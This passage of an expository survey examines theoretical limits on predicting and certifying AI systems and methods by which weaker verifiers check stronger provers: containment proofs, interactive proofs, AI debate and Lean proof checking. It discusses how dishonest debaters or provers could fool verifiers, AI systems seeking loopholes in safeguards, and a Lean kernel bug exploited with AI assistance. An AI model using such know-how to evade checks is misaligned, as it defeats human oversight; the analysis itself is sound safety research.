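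So no real machine could write for long the sequences that only a complex predictor can learn. A real system's description length doesn't prevent a small program from eventually learning to predict it, but the time and data required do. After only 100 bits, Legg's short program would have to take more than 10^60 steps. It also doesn't try the target's own program until it has seen as many bits of output as that program is long. That could be up to 1.6 × 10^13 bits for a network with a trillion 16-bit weights, and the short program may make any number of mistakes before then.

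### Certifying: the halting problem and Rice's theorem

A predictor in Legg's setting sees only the target's output. Someone who wants to certify a system often has its code, and might hope to use it to prove that the system will never do something harmful. The limits on such proofs go back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

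If a program H could always correctly predict whether a program stops on a given input, one could write a program D that reads any program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own code, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D. This proof uses the diagonal construction again. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, most known limits on deduction rely on Cantor's argument and the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

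In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything that programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a short proof, which works like this for the property "answers 4 when asked for 2 + 2":

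1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program that first runs M on w and, if M stops, works as an ordinary calculator.
3. The new program answers 4 if M stops on w, and otherwise never answers.
4. Anyone who could always decide whether a program answers 4 could therefore solve the halting problem.

These proofs apply to verifiers of any length, so they cannot show that a verifier fails because it is small. Even a verifier far larger than the program D would be wrong about D.

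Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, not to how it is written. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, an algorithm can easily decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. The way a program is written often guarantees something about how it will behave. If the last step of a program deletes every 7 from its output, and the program has no other way to output anything, then it will never output a 7, even if the rest of the program is a trillion weights that nobody understands.

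A verifier that approves only programs with a final step like this is sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe program. It isn't complete, because it rejects programs that lack this step but still never output a 7. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always reaches a verdict and is both sound and complete for all programs. It still allows sound verifiers that reject some safe programs, and how useful they are depends on how many good systems they reject.

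### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to superintelligence. Their machine has a program R, and its input D is the state of the world. A perfect guard would need a function Harm(R, D) that says whether running R on D will harm people. To show that there is no such function, they define a two-line program, HaltHarm(T, I):

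1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

This program harms people exactly when T stops on I, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine.

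The proof does not depend on the system being intelligent. A web browser also runs almost any program that a website sends it, so by the same argument, no algorithm can perfectly vet everything a browser might do. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people are confident, for practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war, although nobody has proved it. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they base that doubt on its abilities, not on the theorem.

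The theorem also requires a guard that never raises a false alarm, because it defines containment as blocking harmful programs and allowing all others. A more cautious guard could refuse any program that contains the instruction "harm humans". It would stop HaltHarm at once, without solving the halting problem. It would also stop HaltHarm in the cases where T runs forever and nobody gets hurt, which most people would happily accept. In reality, harm doesn't come as a labelled instruction, and the proof leaves out the hard part of the guard's work, which is recognising it.

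In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021), Sevilla and Burden object that engineers want to verify particular programs, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Researchers have formally verified that an operating system meets its specification. Sevilla and Burden also question the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, because its designers could build it not to. They don't claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict in practice, and they regard its unintended consequences as a serious risk.

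This last assumption by Alfonseca and colleagues has partly held up since 2021, as AI agents now routinely write and run programs. But the people who deploy an agent can give each program a time limit, which removes the undecidability. They can find out whether a program will delete a file within its first million steps by running it for a million steps on a copy of the system. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes this a design principle. It accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and proposes building models from operations already proved safe, with a constraint that forces the model to stop.

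A time limit makes the question decidable. A language model with maximum prompt and answer lengths always stops, so trying every prompt would settle what it can do, but there are far too many prompts to try. Better methods have to use the structure of the particular system, and Rice's theorem implies nothing about how well they can work.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem on more technical grounds, developing a separate formal theory of traits people might want in a machine, such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, he finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an algorithm can decide if a machine has such a trait. Some traits may be undecidable, but each case needs its own proof. The proof for "answers 4" shows one way the argument can fail. It needs a program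 that first runs M and then becomes a calculator, so it does not carry over to a class of machines that excludes such programs.

### How large a decider has to be

An undecidable problem may still be solvable for all programs up to a fixed size. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers, which are simple Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, nobody knew how long a five-state machine could run before stopping, and the longest known run was 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of the nearly 17 trillion machines with five states and two symbols runs for longer and then stops.

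As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, an algorithm that decides the problem has to become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. For the halting problem, a short argument shows how quickly. Suppose that a decider of k bits can tell, for every program of up to n bits, whether it stops:

1. Use the decider to find all the programs of up to n bits that stop.
2. Run them and list their outputs.
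3. Print the first string that is not on the list.

No program of n bits or fewer prints this string. But the procedure prints it, and can be written as a program containing only the k-bit decider, the number n and a few fixed instructions. That program's length is k plus a small amount that grows like log n, and it must be greater than n. So the decider needs almost n bits.

About n bits are also enough. If the decider stores how many programs of up to n bits eventually stop, it can run every program of up to n bits side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will run forever.

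The compression argument is a theorem when applied to certifying whether programs stop. A verifier that can decide this for every program up to a given length must be about as long as the longest of those programs. Like Theorem 4.3, this applies to a verifier that must be right about every such program, and it doesn't limit what a short verifier can prove about one of them. The long verifier would also take hopelessly long to run, because it must keep running until the slowest program that ever stops has finished.

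### Chaitin's theorem and complex outputs

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer can generate proofs one after another. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every sound formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L.

To see why, suppose that the axioms and a program that searches through all their proofs together take 1,000 bits. Now suppose the program is set to look for a proof that some specific string has complexity above 2,000, and to print the string when it finds one. The number 2,000 takes 11 bits to write, so the whole program has little more than 1,011 bits. If it ever finished, it would print a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the program never finishes and no such proof exists. Nearly every string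 of a million coin tosses has complexity close to a million, but this system can't prove that any particular one has complexity above 2,000.

In Chaitin's theorem, the verifier's description length does matter, because a system with longer axioms can have a higher limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy mention a conjecture that the theorems of a theory can't be much more complex than the theory itself. But people rarely want to prove that something is complex, and the same 1,000-bit system can prove other facts about a complex string, such as that a string of a million coin tosses ends in 0.

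Hasan applies Chaitin's theorem to AI policies. He encodes an interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and the policy) as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. His theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is correct and follows directly from Chaitin's theorem, since a proof of the whole statement would also prove its second half. But his corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant strings above a given complexity, holds only if P(x) itself is unprovable for some of those strings.

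A simple policy, under which a string complies exactly when its first bit is 0, shows that the corollary is false. Hasan assumes that, for some fixed d and infinitely many m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. This policy satisfies the assumption with d = 1, because half of the strings of each length begin with 0. Some of these strings are as complex as strings can be, but a verifier can certify every one of them by reading its first bit.

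Changing the search program to look for a proof of P(x) alone would not rescue the corollary. The first proof it finds could be for the string "0", which leads to no contradiction because nobody has claimed that this string is complex.

Hasan's recommendation that AI systems attach a proof to each output also conflicts with the corollary. In his definition, a verifier certifies an output if *any* proof of P(x) exists in the formal system. If no such proof exists, the AI system can't attach one either. The recommendation may still be good, because finding a proof can take far longer than checking it.

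The argument works for properties that imply high complexity, as in Legg's paper. By Theorem 4.3, a program that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of about n. Proving that a particular program can do this would therefore also prove that the program is complex, and beyond some n a given formal system cannot provide such a proof. Legg puts this limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems. Extremely general predictors exist, but nobody can prove that a particular program is one. The same problem would affect a policy that required every encryption key to have no short description, but not a policy against collisions or malicious code, because whether an output complies with the latter does not depend on how short its description is.

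*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which Hasan credits as his inspiration, has a similar gap. It claims that for any policy on what users may ask, some harmful prompts will get past every filter. In the proof, x is a prompt that the policy forbids, and the truth that the filter cannot prove is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". But a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, although it would be useless. Attacks on real AI systems are better evidence about existing filters than the theorem is. Attackers regularly get past these filters, and Vassilev cites research in which they nearly always succeed.

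### Broader claims that verification is impossible

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use results like these to argue that nobody can ever verify advanced AI. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five such arguments, one of them about how much computation checking takes. That argument uses a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and an AI policy that reads their values and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. One combination that makes the formula false proves the policy unsafe, but no known method of proving that there is no such combination is always much faster than trying them all. Computer scientists call problems of this kind coNP-complete.

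This result concerns computing time, not the verifier's size. It is also a worst-case result, and many formulas are easy to check. Yao replies that the worst case is the relevant one for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals will look for situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about rare inputs, but the theorem is about policies that are hard to check. A system that searches for loopholes after release doesn't make its own weights harder to analyse by doing so. To make a policy harder to check, it would have to influence its own design or a successor's.

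Yao says that the result still holds if the verifier tolerates a small error rate, provided the tolerance is below the smallest error rate a flawed policy can have. If all m-bit inputs are equally likely, that smallest rate is one in 2^m. Yao considers one failure in a billion a realistic requirement that lies well inside the intractable region for complex systems. But one in a billion is below one in 2^m only if m is 29 or less. A system with 29-bit inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can often test them all. For systems with longer inputs, the theorem does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion.

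Another of Yao's arguments does concern size. He claims that the rules of safe behaviour contain more information than any feasible network can store. This claim is about the target network, so it would make a safe system hard to build but has no bearing on how large a verifier must be. He also doesn't estimate how much information the rules contain. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, enough to store two million one-megabyte books, although a network needs its weights for other things too.

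Yao also argues that safe policies are so rare that they have "measure zero", which means that a policy drawn at random has zero probability of being safe. As evidence, he reports that 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn simple policies (0.372%) met his safety threshold. The threshold allowed a small chance of harm, so this result is consistent with the theorem, which is about perfect safety. But it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a policy that is safe enough.

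Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to argue against certifying a system over an unlimited range of inputs. For systems that run on finite hardware, he relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no algorithm can list all the sentences of logic that are true of every finite structure. This is because, for any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that is true of some finite structure exactly when the machine stops. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, and he offers this as an answer to Melo and colleagues.

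The conclusion depends on requiring a guarantee that covers hardware of every finite size. Gumbau Mezquita says that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one configuration, although the search may take impossibly long. He wants the wider guarantee because an AI system that rewrites itself could turn into almost anything. He uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property. This applies to systems free to rewrite themselves in certain disruptive ways. If developers permit only a fixed set of harmless changes, such as changes that never touch the step that deletes the 7s, the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this and regards it as a loss of generality.

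A later part of the paper considers a verifier that can observe the target's behaviour only on a limited set of inputs. The target could change its behaviour on one input outside that set without the verifier noticing. This is true of any verifier that relies on tests, whatever its size or intelligence, because it can't see what the target does on untested inputs. Gumbau Mezquita then claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time has this limitation, which is wrong for a verifier that can read the code. For example, if a program's only instruction is to print 0, a short proof covers all of its infinitely many inputs.

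He also argues that only a general AI can adequately supervise a general AI, so every supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, without end. His reason is that the supervisor must be able to represent everything the target might do, and so must be able to run any program. But a universal Turing machine with only 22 rules can run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent or think it needs a supervisor.

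In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also start from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel's theorems show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The researchers infer that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. For a universal machine, this is true of its behaviour over all inputs together, but its behaviour on a particular input can be entirely predictable, as when the input is a program that prints "hello" and stops. The theorems do not establish how much of a system's everyday behaviour is undecidable.

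Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more careful about what such theorems prove. He surveys results on the difficulty of verification, including proofs that checking even simple properties of a neural network can take a great deal of computation. He notes that these are worst-case results, so some restricted systems may still be easy to verify. He argues that no general procedure can guarantee alignment in every situation a system might meet after its release. Part of his argument is not mathematical and would apply however large the verifier was. Certifying a system requires someone to state the property it should have, but people disagree about what they want from AI, change their minds, and may change them because of AI.

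None of these broader results depends on the verifier being smaller than the target. Most assume a verifier that must handle every possible system, must never give a false positive or a false negative, or can see only a limited sample of behaviour. The hardest cases can also be created deliberately. Großmann cites cryptographic work showing that some harmful behaviour can escape every efficient inspection.

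## Mathematical proofs that a weak verifier can check a stronger system's answers

Despite the limits on prediction and certification, a smaller verifier can check many of a larger system's answers, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. The difference in work is easy to calculate for multiplying large tables of numbers.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose a verifier sends an untrusted computer two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and gets back a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, which takes n multiplications. Computing all n² entries in the ordinary way therefore takes n³ multiplications, or 10^12 when n = 10,000.

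In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check C:

1. Choose a list r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if steps 2 and 3 give different lists.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so one round takes 3n², or 3 × 10^8. A correct C always passes.

As an example of a wrong answer, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If r is (1, 0), the second column, which contains the error, is multiplied by 0, so both steps give (19, 43) and the check misses it.

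The same reasoning works for any size. If C has a wrong entry in column j, switching the jth number in r between 0 and 1 changes the discrepancy in that entry's row, so the discrepancy can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Those 20 rounds take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, less than a hundredth of the work of recomputing the product.

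The verifier also needs little working memory. It can read the matrices one row at a time and keep only r and the product of B and r, which total 20,000 numbers, compared with 300 million in the three matrices.

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a customer could use a test like this to confirm that a company had run a large batch of prompts through the network it advertised. The test would show only that the arithmetic was right, and a network can still give bad medical advice when its arithmetic is right.

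### Programs that check other programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general definition in 1989. A program checker takes a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must almost always approve its answer. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must almost always report a fault.

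Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than the program, not counting time spent waiting for the program, by a factor that grows without limit as the inputs get larger. Without this requirement, a checker could solve the problem again, and its programmer might repeat the original programmer's mistake. A checker that doesn't have time to solve the problem has to use a different method. Freivalds' test meets the requirement because 3n² becomes an ever smaller fraction of n³ as n grows.

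Blum and Kannan's best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Suppose a program reports that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, and has the program test whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs are different, a correct program will answer yes exactly when the coin chose the first one. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the coin chose, so the program can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

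The checker never computes independently whether the graphs match. A pass is evidence only that the program is right about this pair, and the program may still be wrong about others.

### Interactive proofs

The graph test works only if the program can't see the coin. Interactive proofs use such secrets to guard against a prover that may be trying to deceive the verifier. An honest prover can get any true claim accepted, while any prover, however powerful, has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

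In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum that is far too long for it to calculate. It applies directly to Yao's example of an AI policy that is safe only if a logical formula is true for every combination of values.

Take the formula "x or y", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

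equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up f over all four combinations gives 3, because the formula is false when x and y are both 0. A dishonest prover wants the verifier to believe that the policy is always safe, so it claims that the total is 4.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial h(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The correct answer is x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total. The correct answer would give 3, so the prover has to lie. It sends 2x + 1, which gives 4.
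3. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15 there.
4. The verifier calculates f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8, and rejects the claim.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so any false line the prover sends has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing the check. If there are more variables, the verifier can't easily do step 4 itself, so it makes the prover justify the number 15 in another round. Each round removes another variable, until the verifier needs only one value of f at a random point.

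A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of values, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If no variable appears more than ten times and the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2^100, a false claim passes with probability below 1 in 10^27. So a verifier can become almost certain that a formula has no exceptions without trying every combination. The prover would still have to add up about 10^30 terms to answer honestly with the standard method.

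Later in 1990, Adi Shamir extended the protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an interactive proof can establish every "yes" answer to a verifier whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. Some of these computations may take exponential time, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes.

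One PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Vinge's Principle implies that a weak player can't predict every move of a perfect one, but Shamir's theorem shows that the weak player can check the perfect player's claim that a position is won.

The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing time, which no real AI system has. Later researchers designed doubly-efficient proofs, in which the prover does a realistic amount of work and the verifier does much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe these proofs as letting a verifier give a long computation to an untrusted machine and confirm the result in time roughly proportional to the length of the input.

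### Verifiers with almost no memory

Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved in 1989 that a verifier can check some very hard claims even if its working memory stays the same size for inputs of any length. One such claim is that a given program eventually stops. The prover sends the verifier a record of the program's entire run. If the program does stop, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability. If it doesn't, the verifier will almost never accept the claim, but it may run forever instead of rejecting it, so this does not solve the halting problem.

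The verifier can't store the record, but it has to check that each stage follows from the one before. That check reduces to deciding whether two long rows of marks have the same length without counting them. Freivalds had found a way to do this too. Suppose the rows have n and m marks, and one coin is tossed per mark. The chance of getting only heads is a = 2^−n for the first row and b = 2^−m for the second.

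- With two coins per mark, the chance of all heads is a² for the first row and b² for the second.
- With one coin for every mark in both rows, the chance of all heads is ab.

Since a² + b² is greater than 2ab unless a = b, the verifier can compare the rows' lengths by repeatedly making each of the two-coin trials once and the one-coin trial twice, and tallying how often each kind comes up all heads. The two tallies are equal on average if the rows have the same length, and otherwise the two-coin tally is at least 25% higher on average. The verifier only has to remember two small tallies and whether the current trial has produced a tail. But it needs an enormous amount of time, because even for rows of just 20 marks, all heads comes up only about once in 10^12 trials.

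Streaming interactive proofs are more practical. In 2011, Graham Cormode, Justin Thaler and Ke Yi published work on a verifier that sees a large body of data only once, as it arrives, while the prover stores all of it. Suppose a retailer has a trillion possible product codes and wants the exact sum of the squares of their sales figures, which measures how concentrated sales are. Working alone, the retailer would need memory roughly proportional to the number of codes. With an untrusted prover, it can check the answer in about 40 rounds while storing a few dozen numbers.

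This works because the last step of sum-check needs a polynomial's value at only one random point. The verifier can choose that point before the data arrives, keep it secret, and update the value with each sale. So the verifier can check the answer using a tiny fraction of the prover's working memory.

### When the answer depends on human judgement

All of these methods need an exact mathematical description of the claim. Nobody has a formula for the human judgement that decides whether a contract is fair or a research report is sound, so theorists treat that judgement as a black box that returns answers without the reasoning behind them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary black box.

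In sum-check, the verifier could calculate f(7, 0), even though x was supposed to be either true or false, because it had a formula for f. This step fails when f is a person's judgment. A lawyer can say whether a contract is fair with or without its third clause, but setting the variable for that clause to 7 doesn't describe a contract the lawyer could judge.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way round this in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides who has won. In the board game Hex, for example, Alice claims that she can win from a given position and names a move, Bob names his best reply, and they continue until the game ends. The judge looks only at the final board. If Alice's claim is true, she can win whatever Bob plays, and if it is false, Bob can beat her. Chen, Kalai and Xi note in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026)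 that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, and that this remains true with a black box.

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge has to make only one easy judgement, at the end, but a judge who misreads the final board gives the victory to the wrong side.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced the debaters' work. A search by halving shows how. Suppose a computation takes a million steps, some of which involve a human judgement. Alice states what the computation's memory contained halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on that half, and after 20 exchanges only one step is left, which the verifier checks by asking a person.

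Their theorem covers any computation of T steps that uses S units of memory. The debaters need time proportional to T log T, and the verifier needs time proportional to S log T. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation. An honest debater can win within these limits even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. If people always answer a given question the same way, the honest side wins every time. If their answers vary, its probability of winning has to exceed one half by a fixed margin, and the verifier can then reduce the error by repeating the debate and taking a majority vote.

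The paper's example is a model that drafts legal contracts. During training, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, whatever its length. Once the model was in use, nobody would judge the debates, and users would trust a contract unless the opposing model found a flaw. The main requirement is that the model can write out its reasoning in enough detail that careful people with plenty of time could judge every step.

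In the halving search, Bob can find the mistaken half because he can run the same computation himself. He may not be able to find the mistake when Alice invents her own argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate.

Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, which means that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The number is actually the product of two large primes of similar size. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Alice argues that there is no divisor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. To win by guessing, he would have to pick the right half about 1,000 times in a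 row. Otherwise the debate ends at a number that isn't a divisor, and Alice wins. A judge who knew about the standard test would side with Bob, but many questions have no such test.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by restricting the arguments Alice may use. Suppose her claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a question support it. Alice says 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are misreported. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of picking a misreported one.

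If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false report could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol's rules, she loses if he instead shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, calculated from how the sub-claims combine. When Alice says that two thirds of a large set of papers support her, ρ is 4. Bob can always choose a sub-claim so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false one.

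Each sub-claim may need its own argument, so the debate can go down several levels before a person judges the last sub-claim. With d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would expose a false claim with 99% probability. Judging every paper at every level could take nearly a million (99³) judgements. The advantage shrinks as arguments get longer. With ten levels and ρ = 4, the debate would require millions of repetitions.

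Honest debaters need only a realistic amount of computing time, although Alice must be able to break her claims down correctly. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate (2025), an earlier protocol for the same kinds of argument, guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

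Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on a given question, because any such protocol needs a number of queries proportional to ρ^d. Alice's argument about the 600-digit number has a ρ of only 2, since it splits each claim into two, but it has about 1,000 levels. A rule that limits both ρ and the number of levels would stop her from using it, but it would also stop honest debaters from using any true argument of that form, so the protocol is sound for such questions but not complete.

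### A proof from a single model

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on having such a pair, and show that one model is sometimes enough. They assume the answer being checked is robust, meaning it would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements behind it were different.

If a result depends on a million judgements and ε is 1%, the result can be false only if more than 10,000 of the judgements are wrong. If that many are wrong, a verifier who asks a person 460 of the questions, chosen at random, will find at least one wrong answer with 99% probability. But the verifier doesn't know which million questions come up in the computation, and has too little computing power to run it and find out. The prover therefore also gives an interactive proof that it has reported the questions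 correctly. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover starts by sending a checksum, a short summary that prevents it from changing its account later.

The prover needs only a realistic amount of computing time. The number of human judgements grows in proportion to 1/ε and, in one version, to the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers. That version is secure even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, while a faster version is secure only against provers with realistic power. No such proof can work for every computation, because when the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

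Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and that developers can often create it by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this approach has limits for a long legal contract, which is their own example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, five people judge each one, and a single bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable. Changing three of the 5,000 answers can reverse the verdict, so ε is below 0.0006. The verifier then needs more than 1,600 judgements, which would take longer than having one person read all 1,000 passages.

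Debate is better than random spot checks at catching a single bad comma or a back door in a large computer program, provided that the opposing debater can find it. A spot check will probably miss the flaw, but an opponent who finds it can point to the exact line.

None of these protocols corrects a judge who is consistently wrong about the simple questions, because the theorems define a correct answer as one that follows from the judge's own verdicts.

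### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a fixed set of logical rules can replace the human judge. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

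The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments detailed enough for a computer to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he released it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human yet understood it. Yet the day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

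In Lean, a program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. It checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, just as an arbiter can check that every move in a chess game was legal without knowing why the players chose it. Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked other Lean users how much code this involved. Floris van Doorn tentatively estimated about 20,000 lines for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for independently written checkers. By that estimate, the proof is about 850 times as long as the kernel.

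*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted each file. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the problem for about six weeks, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026).

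A third checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined to check the proof because it didn't support one of the proof's constructions. That version was incomplete, but declining the proof did not make it unsound.

These checkers have short descriptions and need little time, but they can need a lot of memory. The exported proof fills 61.6 GB, and con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory to check it. The checkers also have to go through the entire proof, whereas the sum-check verifier avoids nearly all of the prover's work.

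### Why several checkers were needed

A verifier with a bug may accept false claims, and a capable prover might look for such a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on a discussion site, quotes the developers' explanation that Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance and that it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug made it possible to prove any statement. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

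In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of doing the mathematics, though he had not seen an agent do this without being asked. In response to the bugs, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That guarantee relies on set theory, and users still have to trust the hardware that runs the checker. Others wrote more checkers, and by late November the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, was comparing 36 of them on a collection of valid and invalid proofs. The official kernel accepted all 150 valid proofs and rejected all 97 invalid ones.

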